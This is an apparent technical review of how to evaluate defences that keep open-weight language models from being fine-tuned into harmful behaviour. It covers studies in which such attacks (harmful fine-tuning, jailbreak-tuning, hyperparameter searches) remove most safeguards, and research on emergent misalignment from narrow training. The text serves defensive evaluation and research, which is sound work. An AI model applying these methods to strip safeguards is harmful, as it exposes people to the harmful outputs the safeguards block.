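Zloczower and colleagues tested their prediction on six of the fifteen defences. Vaccine, VAA and a method they call SAM-unlearning train the model to stay safe under small disturbances. Booster and CTRAP simulate one harmful training step, after which Booster is meant to block further learning and CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text. Undoing this training should then damage the model's general ability.

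Each defence was built on four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Each resulting model was attacked at three peak learning rates ($10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$), giving 72 runs of 3,375 steps with 21 checkpoints each.

Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. The average is stronger evidence than the count, which includes a run where the score rose by only 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest rate, all six defended models ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of tokens as in the undefended model. Many of these defences therefore failed before training went beyond an ordinary budget.

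General ability, measured as average accuracy on four standard tests, distinguishes the attacks that succeeded from those that partly destroyed the model. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
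| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely on Llama-2, where the attack improved the model's test scores. VAA helped the developer on Qwen3, because the attacker's final model answered test questions only about as well as guessing.

VAA on Zephyr is the exception in the study. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. But the defence had already cut Zephyr's ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, which is a large loss for a developer to accept. The attack also lasted only three epochs, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the defence would survive a longer one.

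The study has other limits. Every run used the same seed, dataset and objective, and all the attacks used LoRA, so we can't tell how strong full-parameter training would have been. The study includes no defence that works by removing harmful information, such as RepNoise. For four of the defences, the researchers also chose the settings partly by performance on the same ability questions reported in the results, which may overstate those models' ability at release. These limits don't change the conclusion for the defences that failed, since one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken. They matter more for VAA on Zephyr, the only case where untried attacks could still change the conclusion.

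### Ten thousand steps against filtered models

Deep Ignorance is the strongest published case for a safeguard that survives long training. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the total. For comparison, they trained an unfiltered model and protected it with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations for harmful text.

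O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by training it for two epochs on scientific text about biological threats, 305 million tokens in total, with batches of 16 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. They ran the attack four times per model, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The models trained on filtered data resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as the post-training defences. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change these models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

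These results support a claim of resistance to a much larger budget than usual, but for three reasons the claim is narrower than the number of steps suggests. First, the curves show the mean of the four runs, which can hide a single successful run. Second, all the attacks used the same learning rate. Third, the models had little biology knowledge to begin with. On a version of WMDP-Bio that excludes questions answerable by shortcuts, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered ones 34 to 35, so an attack had to recover only about nine points to match the unfiltered model.

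This is compatible with the result from Rosati and colleagues, who got a filtered Deep Ignorance model past 60 per cent in around 200 steps. They trained on WMDP-Bio questions, so their model could learn the format and its shortcuts along with some biology, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents. Evaluators therefore have to state the training data when they make a claim such as "resists 10,000 steps".

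O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps are enough, and concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That sum also paid for expert-written questions, so it is only a loose guide to the price of training text. Still, the possible scarcity of data is a reason to state budgets in distinct examples as well as steps.

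Attackers also have options besides longer training. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with passages that contained the answers, none of their models withstood the attack, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking.

### Which checkpoint to score

An attacker can save the weights many times during a run and keep whichever copy is most useful. A security claim should score the model in the same way:

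$$S=\max_{t\le T}\{\,h(t) : u(t)\ge(1-\delta)\,u_0\,\}.$$

Here $u_0$ is the general ability before the attack, and $\delta$ is the share of it that the attacker is willing to lose. Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on $\delta$. Zephyr defended with CTRAP ended with 87 per cent of the ability it had at release, so its final checkpoint counts as a successful attack if $\delta$ is 15 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent. If $u_0$ is instead the ability of the undefended Zephyr, the final checkpoint kept only 75 per cent. Evaluators should fix both $u_0$ and $\delta$ before the attack.

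Other stopping rules select different checkpoints. In the run against VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model deteriorated, so scoring only the last checkpoint understates the peak by about a third. Keeping the checkpoint with the best general ability would tend to mean scoring an early one in such a run and finding little harm.

Stopping a safety test when the training loss levels off can end the run before the behaviour of interest appears. This stopping rule is common in ordinary fine-tuning, where it saves computation and limits overfitting. The best evidence that behaviour can appear after the loss levels off comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

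Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code for about 40 steps and scored checkpoints during training. For each model, they looked for the last checkpoint that did not behave significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. The models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent by step 8, and its behaviour deteriorated only afterwards. An evaluator who stopped training it at step 8 would have found a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise seemed harmless.

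Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and much earlier, on average after learning only 38.6 per cent of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between the medical data and their test questions about harm. An attack on refusals resembles the medical case, since the attacker trains directly on the behaviour that the evaluators measure. Late effects are more likely when the test covers something that the training data don't contain.

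Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a closer link between misalignment and training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried on one model gave clearly better behaviour at the same or a lower loss. The logarithmic relationship fits with misalignment appearing late in training, because a fall in loss from 0.10 to 0.05 would matter as much as one from 1.0 to 0.5, even though the loss curve already looks flat on an ordinary plot.

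A safeguard can also fail late in training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that preventing a model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent. The misalignment returned under prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. For these reasons, evaluators should continue the run after the loss levels off and choose the checkpoint by its harmfulness and capability scores.

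### Choosing on one set of prompts, reporting on another

Luck inflates the score of the most harmful checkpoint, just as it inflates the score of the best of many attacks. Suppose that 21 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 30 per cent, and that the evaluators test each on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}}\approx0.046.$$

If the errors were independent, the highest of the 21 scores would on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, at 39 per cent. Using the same questions every time makes the errors similar, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

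Evaluators can avoid this bias by splitting the prompts before the attack, choosing the checkpoint with one part and reporting its score on the other. Unlike most mistakes in these tests, using the same prompts for both steps makes a safeguard look worse than it is. It also inflates the undefended reference model's score if evaluators choose that model's checkpoint in the same way, so the difference between the two scores is less distorted than either score alone.

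### A midway checkpoint and a short attack

Checkpoints from one long run don't show what attackers with smaller budgets would achieve, because the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length of the run. In Zloczower and colleagues' attacks, the rate rose for 337 steps and then decayed until step 3,375. The table compares four of their checkpoints with runs planned to end at the same steps, assuming that the learning rate in these runs would warm up for a tenth of their length and then decay to zero. The sum of the learning rates, in multiples of the peak rate, indicates how far the weights could have moved.

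| Step | Sum of rates in the long run | Sum in a run of that length | Rate in the long run at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6 | 17 | 9% of peak |
| 104 | 16 | 52 | 31% of peak |
| 331 | 162 | 166 | 98% of peak |
| 1,057 | 856 | 529 | 87% of peak |

At step 33, the long run has allowed about a tenth of the movement that a 33-step attack would, so a low harmfulness score at that point mostly reflects the warmup. By step 331, it has allowed almost the same amount of movement as a 331-step attack would, but its learning rate is still near its peak. The shorter run would have finished its decay, which usually lowers the loss further. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their early checkpoints don't show the least training an attacker would need.

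This error makes removing safeguards appear to take more compute than it does. Evaluators can avoid it with separate runs planned for 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, which add 1,430 steps to a 3,000-step attack, less than half its length. Each short run needs its own peak learning rate and warmup. If the longest run hasn't made the model harmful, evaluators can keep doubling its length until harmfulness stops rising, the model loses too much of its general ability, or the attack exceeds the budget in the claim.

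## Random seeds and differences in code

Two evaluators can use the same learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of steps and reach opposite conclusions because their random seeds put the training examples in a different order or their programs calculate the loss differently. Qi and colleagues list seven settings for each attack configuration, but the seed and the program are not among them. In their re-tests of RepNoise and TAR, changing only the seed could turn a failed attack into a successful one, and using a different program made the attacks more reliable.

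### Five runs of the same attack

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues kept the released model and the original code, settings, data and harmfulness classifier. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order, and the attacked model always chose the most probable next token, so the evaluation involved no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

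Runs with shuffling off reproduced the published RepNoise scores. With shuffling on, the published scores still lay within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates ($6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$), the most harmful run on the defended model scored almost as high as the undefended model. RepNoise therefore failed at learning rates for which its developers had reported success.

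The re-test of TAR followed the same pattern. The published figures for the three original attacks fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack scored above 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio, up from 28 per cent before the attack. Random variation in which questions were chosen can't explain so wide a gap, because WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, which gives a score near 30 per cent a standard error of only about 1.3 points.

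The published scores were real, but they came from runs that happened to go badly for the attacker. A program without randomness gives the same score every time because every run uses the same ordering of the examples. The repeated score doesn't show that the result is stable under other orderings, which an attacker is free to try.

Qi and colleagues argue that an acceptable defence has to hold across seeds, because defenders can't control which seed an attacker uses. This supports judging a defence by the worst of five runs, but the undefended reference model then needs five runs too. The most successful of five attacks will usually beat a single attack, even if the two models are equally easy to attack.

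### What the seed controls

When an attack trains all the weights of a finished model, the seed mainly sets the order of the training examples. In a LoRA attack, it also sets the random starting values of one of the two small matrices. Both can affect the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide to testing AI systems, describes an experiment in which Dodge and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, 2,100 times with identical hyperparameters. The starting values of the weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to the differences in results.

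The order of the examples may matter especially for TAR because its first training steps are unstable. If a few full-sized steps can damage the model, the examples in those steps may determine the run's outcome. This would fit with every run recovering most of the lost accuracy after the 100-step warmup, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an identical run. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding errors. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion weights twice more, using the same seed, starting weights and data order. The disguised harmful prompts that worked differed between the new models and the original almost as much as between models pretrained from different seeds.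 An attack run is far shorter than pretraining, so small errors have less time to grow. Still, evaluators who want others to be able to check a surprising result should keep the attacked model's weights as well as the seed.

### Faults in the original code

Qi and colleagues found several faults while rebuilding the two tests. The table shows where each one appeared and what they did about it.

| Code | Fault | Where it appeared | Repair |
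|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Shuffling disabled | Settings of the data loader | Turned shuffling on |
| TAR | Shuffling enabled, but possibly overridden | Data loader after a library had prepared it for several processors | Shuffled the data beforehand |
| RepNoise | Loss included prompts and padding | Labels passed to the model | Calculated the loss on answers only |
| RepNoise | 75.3% of test items also in the training and attack data | Comparison of the datasets | Built separate sets |
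| RepNoise | Harmful examples chosen by individual labels | Repeated prompts with conflicting labels | Used the majority label |

The TAR fault is easy to miss because the code turns shuffling on. The library step could replace the random order with a fixed one, or replace the evaluator's seed with its own default. Someone who ran the attack with five seeds might then have got five nearly identical runs and concluded that the result was stable. Evaluators can catch this by recording the examples in the first few batches of each run and checking that they differ between runs.

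The loss fault arose because Transformers, the programming library that the RepNoise code uses, leaves a token out of the loss only if its label is −100. The attack code copied the input tokens into the labels unchanged, so the loss also covered the harmful questions and the padding, which is filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long. The code supplied a mask marking the padding, but the loss calculation ignores it.

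Suppose a batch has four examples, with prompts of 20 tokens each and answers of 60, 80, 100 and 240 tokens. The program pads every example to 260 tokens, which makes 1,040 positions: 480 for answers, 80 for prompts and 480 for padding. If the loss includes every position, more than half of the positions are unrelated to the behaviour the attacker wants. The loss curve is also misleading, because the average loss can fall steeply as the model learns to predict padding, which is easy, before it has learned much about the answers.

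The overlap between datasets could have biased the result in either direction, because training on the test questions makes both a defence and an attack look stronger than they are. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with separate sets of 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, both still from the BeaverTails family. They found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one, so the defence also failed without the overlap.

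None of these faults stopped the original attack from working on the undefended model, so the reference could not expose them.

### Replacing the trainer

The trainer is the part of the program that loads the examples, calculates the loss and updates the weights. Both original teams had written their own. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, a company that maintains much of the software for open-weight models.

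With this trainer, the attacks on RepNoise succeeded more often and more consistently, and left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful, including the attack with 100 warmup steps, which had already worked with the original code.

The trainer may not explain all of the change for RepNoise. Qi and colleagues also corrected the loss to cover only the answers, and they sampled tokens from the attacked model instead of always taking the most probable one. They kept the original attack and test data, so the overlap between datasets can't explain the difference. But they didn't test the other changes one at a time.

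For TAR, gradient clipping is one plausible cause. The Hugging Face trainer limits the length of the gradient to 1 by default, and early gradients on the TAR model can have lengths above 1,000. If the original trainer had no such limit, the two programs would have run different attacks under the same listed settings. Qi and colleagues didn't examine this explanation.

Batch size can also mean different things in different programs. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR on four processors and added up the gradients of two small batches before each update, so a total batch of 64 meant 8 examples per processor at a time. Someone who enters 64 as the number per processor gets a total batch of 512.

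For these reasons, Qi and colleagues recommend attack code that is widely used and thoroughly tested. A standard trainer may still give unreliable results, because its default settings may not suit a particular defence. When an attack fails, the safest course is to repeat it with a second program. If the results differ, evaluators should find out why before they report that the safeguard held.

### How much results vary without a special defence

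Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the same kind of variation in models without tamper-resistant safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two datasets of harmless questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each pair of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 100. They got another 50 checkpoints by training Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

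They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe instructions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark that a model fulfilled. They also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

| What varied | Effect on harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Seed | Up to 0.09 between runs with the same settings |
| Repeated scoring of one model at temperature 0.7 | Scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before |
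| Temperature, 0 or 0.7 | Slightly higher average at 0.7 for Llama, no clear effect for Mistral |
| Number of epochs | Rose or stayed level after the first epoch |
| Human-written or self-generated answers | Much lower with self-generated answers |

The largest difference between seeds was 0.09, for a Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Typical differences were smaller, and some of the variation came from sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7. In one example, the same fine-tuned model rebuked the user for a racist request one time and fulfilled it another time.

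Fine-tuning on human-written answers made these open-weight models more harmful on average in every combination, so the seed changed the size of the effect more than its direction. The seed could change the conclusion for smaller effects. The scores of Llama models at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with a single fine-tuned model might have found no effect or the opposite effect.

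Seeds had much larger effects on TAR, where recovery ranged from almost none to nearly full depending on the seed. Evaluators therefore can't repeat the attack only on the undefended reference and assume that results for the defended model will vary as little.

Average scores can also hide disagreement between runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions. On one small dataset, the mean was 70 per cent and the standard deviation was 18 points, probably because some runs failed to learn the task.

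The error bars in a paper may leave out variation caused by random seeds and differences in code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares LoRA runs that differ only in their seed, using a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The usual margin of error for a test of that size was 3.4 percentage points, but variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The usual margin accounts only for the choice of questions, not for how the score would change if someone trained the model again.

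### How many runs are enough

Suppose that an attack configuration succeeds with probability $p$ each time someone runs it with a new seed. Success means that the model passes the harmfulness threshold and stays usable. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that works one time in five has about a 33 per cent chance ($0.8^5$) of failing in all of five runs. An evaluator who saw only those failures might report that the safeguard was durable.

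The same formula shows how little a series of failures rules out. The 95 per cent upper limit $p_U$ is the success rate at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs | Chance of at least one success if $p=0.2$ | Upper limit on $p$ if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
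| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 14% |
| 59 | Over 99.9% | 5% |

If five runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit. It takes 59 runs, all failures, to bring that limit down to 5 per cent. When all $n$ runs fail and $n$ is large, the limit is close to $3/n$.

Even 59 failures may offer little security, because an attacker can also make repeated attempts. The first success takes $1/p$ runs on average, or 20 runs at a success rate of 5 per cent. The long attacks on the Deep Ignorance models took about 34 GPU-hours each, so 20 would take about 680. That might stop a hobbyist, but probably not a well-funded group. Evaluators should therefore convert the limit into the average GPU-hours an attacker would need, which readers can compare with the budget in the claim.

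The limit applies only to the configuration and program that the evaluators ran. A faulty loss or a poor learning rate might make all 59 runs fail when a corrected version would succeed on the first. If the budget is small, running a few seeds on each of several well-chosen configurations will usually be more informative than running 59 seeds on one.

Unlike a count of failures, individual scores also show how close each run came to succeeding. If an attack must reach 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio to succeed, five runs that all score between 27 and 29 per cent are more reassuring than five that score between 25 and 55, although all ten are failures. A wide spread suggests that the attack sometimes nearly works and that more runs are worthwhile.

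The mean and standard deviation are useful alongside the score from each run, but they are a poor replacement for those scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value with three runs, and from about 0.6 to 2.9 times with five. Scores from unstable attacks may not be normally distributed, because each run tends either to succeed or to break the model.

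### When only one or two runs are possible

Repeating runs on large models takes a lot of compute, but a successful attack needs few repeats if its score holds up on new questions. For example, the single runs by Zloczower and colleagues were enough wherever a defence clearly failed. Evaluators can therefore run the seeds one after another, stop at the first clear success, and save most of their repeats for attacks that fail.

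Repeated attacks on large models can also take less compute than they seem to. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials each on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using LoRA and only 64 harmful examples. The best attack on the Llama model reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93. The trials differed in their settings as well as by chance, so they don't measure variation between seeds, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be slightly too high. But they do show that evaluators can sometimes do more than one or two runs on a large model.

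Evaluators who can't repeat a full test can repeat part of it. *DACE* (2026), a paper on training models to resist harmful prompts, repeats its training with three seeds on one model and reports single runs for the others. It treats differences no larger than the variation between seeds as noise. On one set of adversarial prompts, the two methods it compares differed by 2.35 points, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.17, so the paper counts that difference as real. An evaluator could also repeat an attack on a smaller model with the same safeguard, but results on the larger model may vary more, so this gives only a rough estimate of the spread.

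Repeating only the scoring takes even less compute. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes another method of safety training, found that retraining every model with several seeds would take too much compute, so it instead generates five sets of answers from the same trained model. It notes that this doesn't replace repeated training. In an attack test, repeated scoring would show how precise one attacked model's score is, but not whether another run of the attack would produce a similar model.

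A report based on one or two runs can still be useful if its claims are suitably modest. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) used only ten prompts and no fixed seed to test a defence that combines Vaccine and Booster. They ran the whole process twice with identical settings, including training the defence, and measured refusal rates of 20 and 40 per cent after the attack. They reported both figures and described the differences between defences as an observed pattern, not an established effect. They also acknowledged that they had no undefended baseline, so their results can't show how much any defence helped.

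After a single failed attack, evaluators should write "one run with these settings did not remove the safeguard" and give the score, the seed and the program version, rather than claim that the model resists the attack. One failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 per cent, and two failures only lower that limit to 78 per cent.

A safeguard's strength can also depend on the random seed used to train it. Chang and colleagues gave copies of the same pretrained models identical safety training with different seeds, and the seed accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in how often disguised harmful prompts worked. A developer deciding whether to release one set of weights needs to repeat only the attack, but a researcher who claims that a defence method generally makes models durable should also train the defence more than once.

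## Searching over many configurations

Repeating an attack with new seeds tests one configuration more thoroughly, but an attacker can also change the configuration. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 hand-chosen configurations, most of them close variants of one attack. Evaluators can instead specify a range for each setting and have a program choose each new configuration based on the scores so far. This usually finds stronger attacks, but it also introduces its own errors.

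### What to vary and over what range

The largest published search of this kind comes from TamperBench, an attack toolkit whose current version Hossain and colleagues presented at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. The toolkit's fine-tuning attacks share one search space.

| Setting | Values | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ | Evenly on a logarithmic scale |
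| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 | From the list |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine | From the list |
| Chat template | Plain, instruction and response, or generic chat | From the list |
| LoRA rank (LoRA attacks only) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 | From the list |

Every attack uses a batch size of 16, the AdamW optimizer, and 1,350 training examples. The chat template is the text format that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Earlier studies rarely varied it, but it can affect whether an attack works.

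The logarithmic scale matters because the range of learning rates spans a factor of 1,000. Sampling evenly on an ordinary scale would put 90 per cent of the trials above $10^{-4}$ and only about 3 per cent between $10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, where Rosati and colleagues ran their full-parameter attacks on Llama. Sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale puts about half of the trials in that range.

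Even this small space is too large to try in full. The four listed settings allow $6\times2\times3\times4=144$ combinations, and trying five learning rates for each would bring the total to 720.

The published search also didn't vary warmup, although the toolkit supports it. A longer warmup made Qi and colleagues' full-parameter attack on TAR reliable, so evaluators who reuse the search space should add warmup to it.

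Keeping the optimizer fixed is easier to justify, at least for ordinary models. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which the search could choose SGD or Adafactor as well as AdamW, and the best configurations still used AdamW. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 strengthened the attack more, and the strongest trials then scored about 0.7 on StrongREJECT with similar general ability. But this model had no special defence, and Rosati and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer did change the verdict on models defended with TAR.

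### How the program chooses the next trial

TamperBench uses Optuna, a free program for tuning the settings of machine-learning systems. The user writes an objective function, which takes a set of settings and returns a score. For an attack, this function trains the model with those settings and returns its harmfulness. *Optuna* (2019), the paper that introduced the program, calls each evaluation of the function a trial and the whole search a study.

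Optuna's usual method is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). With the default settings in Optuna's documentation, it works as follows:

1. Run ten trials with random settings.
2. Split the finished trials into a better group, here the most harmful ones, and the rest.
3. Estimate how densely the better group covers each part of the search space, $l(x)$, and do the same for the rest, $g(x)$.
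4. Draw 24 candidate configurations from $l$, and run the one with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$.
5. Add the result and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The ratio is a stand-in for the chance that a new configuration will join the better group. If that group holds a share $\gamma$ of the trials, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{better}\mid x)=\frac{\gamma\,l(x)}{\gamma\,l(x)+(1-\gamma)\,g(x)}.$$

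With $\gamma=0.15$, a configuration with a ratio of 1 has a 15 per cent chance and one with a ratio of 3 has a 35 per cent chance.

The 2024 survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* notes that TPE runs easily in parallel and can handle settings that apply only under some conditions, such as LoRA rank.

TPE's weakness is that it tends to search close to what has already worked. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, traces this to the ratio, which favours a high chance of any improvement over a small chance of a large one. The search ranges more widely when the better group is smaller. One published rule puts the best 15 per cent of trials in that group, and another puts in the best $0.25\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ trials, so after 40 trials the group has six members under the first rule and two under the second. On a mathematical test function, Watanabe's searches had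 tried no points near the best region after 50 trials under either rule. They found it after about 100 trials with the square-root rule and about 500 with the 15 per cent rule.

An attack doesn't need the exact optimum, so 40 trials can still be enough to break a safeguard. When the budget allows more trials, Watanabe recommends several independent searches over one long one.

Three details of the software can also affect the result:

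- Current versions of Optuna model all the settings jointly when there is one objective. Version 4.0 treated each setting separately by default, which can miss the fact that a high learning rate works only in short runs. Reports should therefore give the version.
- The program ignores failed trials when it chooses new settings. If high learning rates crash the training code, the search may keep returning to them, and a 40-trial search may contain only 25 usable results.
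- The user can declare a limit, such as a minimum general ability, which the program then takes into account when it proposes trials. Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness alone and applied their ability limit afterwards, so some of their trials probably went to settings that wreck the model.

### What 40 trials found in 21 models

Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including several with published defences. They used nine attacks:

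- fine-tuning on harmful examples, once with all the weights and once with LoRA;
- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French;
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful training examples so that the model learns to comply when it appears;
- fine-tuning on harmless book text, again with all the weights and with LoRA;
- an embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and optimises a string of artificial input vectors.

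Each fine-tuning attack got 40 trials per model. The embedding attack used fixed settings because a single run took so much computation. Since a broken model can also score as harmful, every configuration that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10 per cent was discarded, and the most harmful of the rest was kept.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack, which is enough to show that none of them is secure against adversarial fine-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most effective attack.

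The averages over the malicious attacks are harder to interpret. The table compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with the post-trained versions that developers release as assistants. The scores come from a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT's ratings. Hossain and colleagues used this model to check their main grader.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
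| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Every Qwen3 model scored lower on harmfulness with post-training than without it, while every Llama model scored higher. An earlier version of the study found the same pattern. In that version, the Llama models refused about equally often before and after post-training, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers to harmful requests. A higher harmfulness score can therefore reflect a more capable starting model rather than a weaker safeguard.

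### How the defences compared

After the malicious attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76 on the same grader. The CRL version, which is trained to group its activations for harmful prompts together so that it can't answer them in detail, averaged 0.70, and the TAR version averaged 0.41.

TAR's result came with a large loss of general capability. Before any attack, the released TAR model answered only 18 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, while the other released defence models scored at least 40 per cent. Part of the loss was due to formatting, since 22 per cent of the model's answers did not give a letter. But TAR still scored only 24 per cent when Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the answers by their content. A model this weak will also tend to write less specific and convincing replies to harmful requests, which lowers its StrongREJECT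 score whether or not the safeguard holds. Even so, at least one attack raised TAR's StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

The ability limit is also a problem for such a model because "10 per cent" can be read in two ways. If it means percentage points, the limit is too lenient, since an attack can lower TAR's score from 18 to 8 per cent, which is below guessing, and still count. If it means a tenth of the original score, an attack no longer counts once TAR gets three more answers wrong on the 140 questions used in the earlier version, which makes TAR look harder to attack than it is. Evaluators should state which they mean and set a minimum score above guessing.

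The results for CRL show how much a defence's ranking depends on the strength of the attacks. In the earlier version, listed at ICLR 2026, Hossain and colleagues found that CRL, then called Triplet, was often the most robust defence that also preserved ability, and that it lowered average harmfulness by 0.25. The harmful fine-tuning attacks used 64 examples, the jailbreak-tuning data were only 2 per cent harmful, and no run exceeded 512 steps. For the KDD version, they used 1,350 examples, made the jailbreak-tuning data entirely harmful, and allowed up to 1,024 steps. The reduction in harmfulness shrank to 0.06 on the second grader. The change of grader may explain some of this, but the stronger data are the more obvious cause. A search can find the best configuration only within the data and ranges that the evaluators choose.

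### Tuning the defence as well

A comparison can also be unfair to the defences. If the attacker gets 40 trials on each model but the defence runs once, with settings its developers chose for a different model, a poor result may be due more to the settings than to the method.

Hossain and colleagues ran into this problem when they rebuilt seven defences. SDD had little effect at the learning rate in its paper, so they used one 40 times higher. The paper on CTRL, which rewrites training data into safer forms, specified 50 passes through the data. That many passes made the model forget much of what it knew, so they cut the number to five, but MMLU-Pro accuracy still fell from about 40 to 8 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did as much damage, so the cause was probably the data or the training settings rather than CTRL's technique.

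They then searched over the settings of two defences, Booster and TAR-V, with 30 trials each. For Booster, they varied the learning rate, the size of the simulated step, the weight of the defence in the loss, the amount of data and several other settings. TAR-V is a simplified version of TAR from another team's code. It simulates a one-step attack, whereas the original simulates 64 steps, so its results are only weak evidence about TAR itself.

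The attack was deliberately weakened to at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data, or about 20 harmful examples at a batch size of 16. Tuning Booster on Qwen3-8B cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full attack still succeeded.

The fall to 0.07 is too large to be luck, so testing Booster untuned would have given a poor estimate of what the method can do. The fall supports a claim about someone who fine-tunes briefly on data with a little harmful content, such as a customer who hides bad examples from a company's filters, but not about an attacker who has the weights and chooses the data freely.

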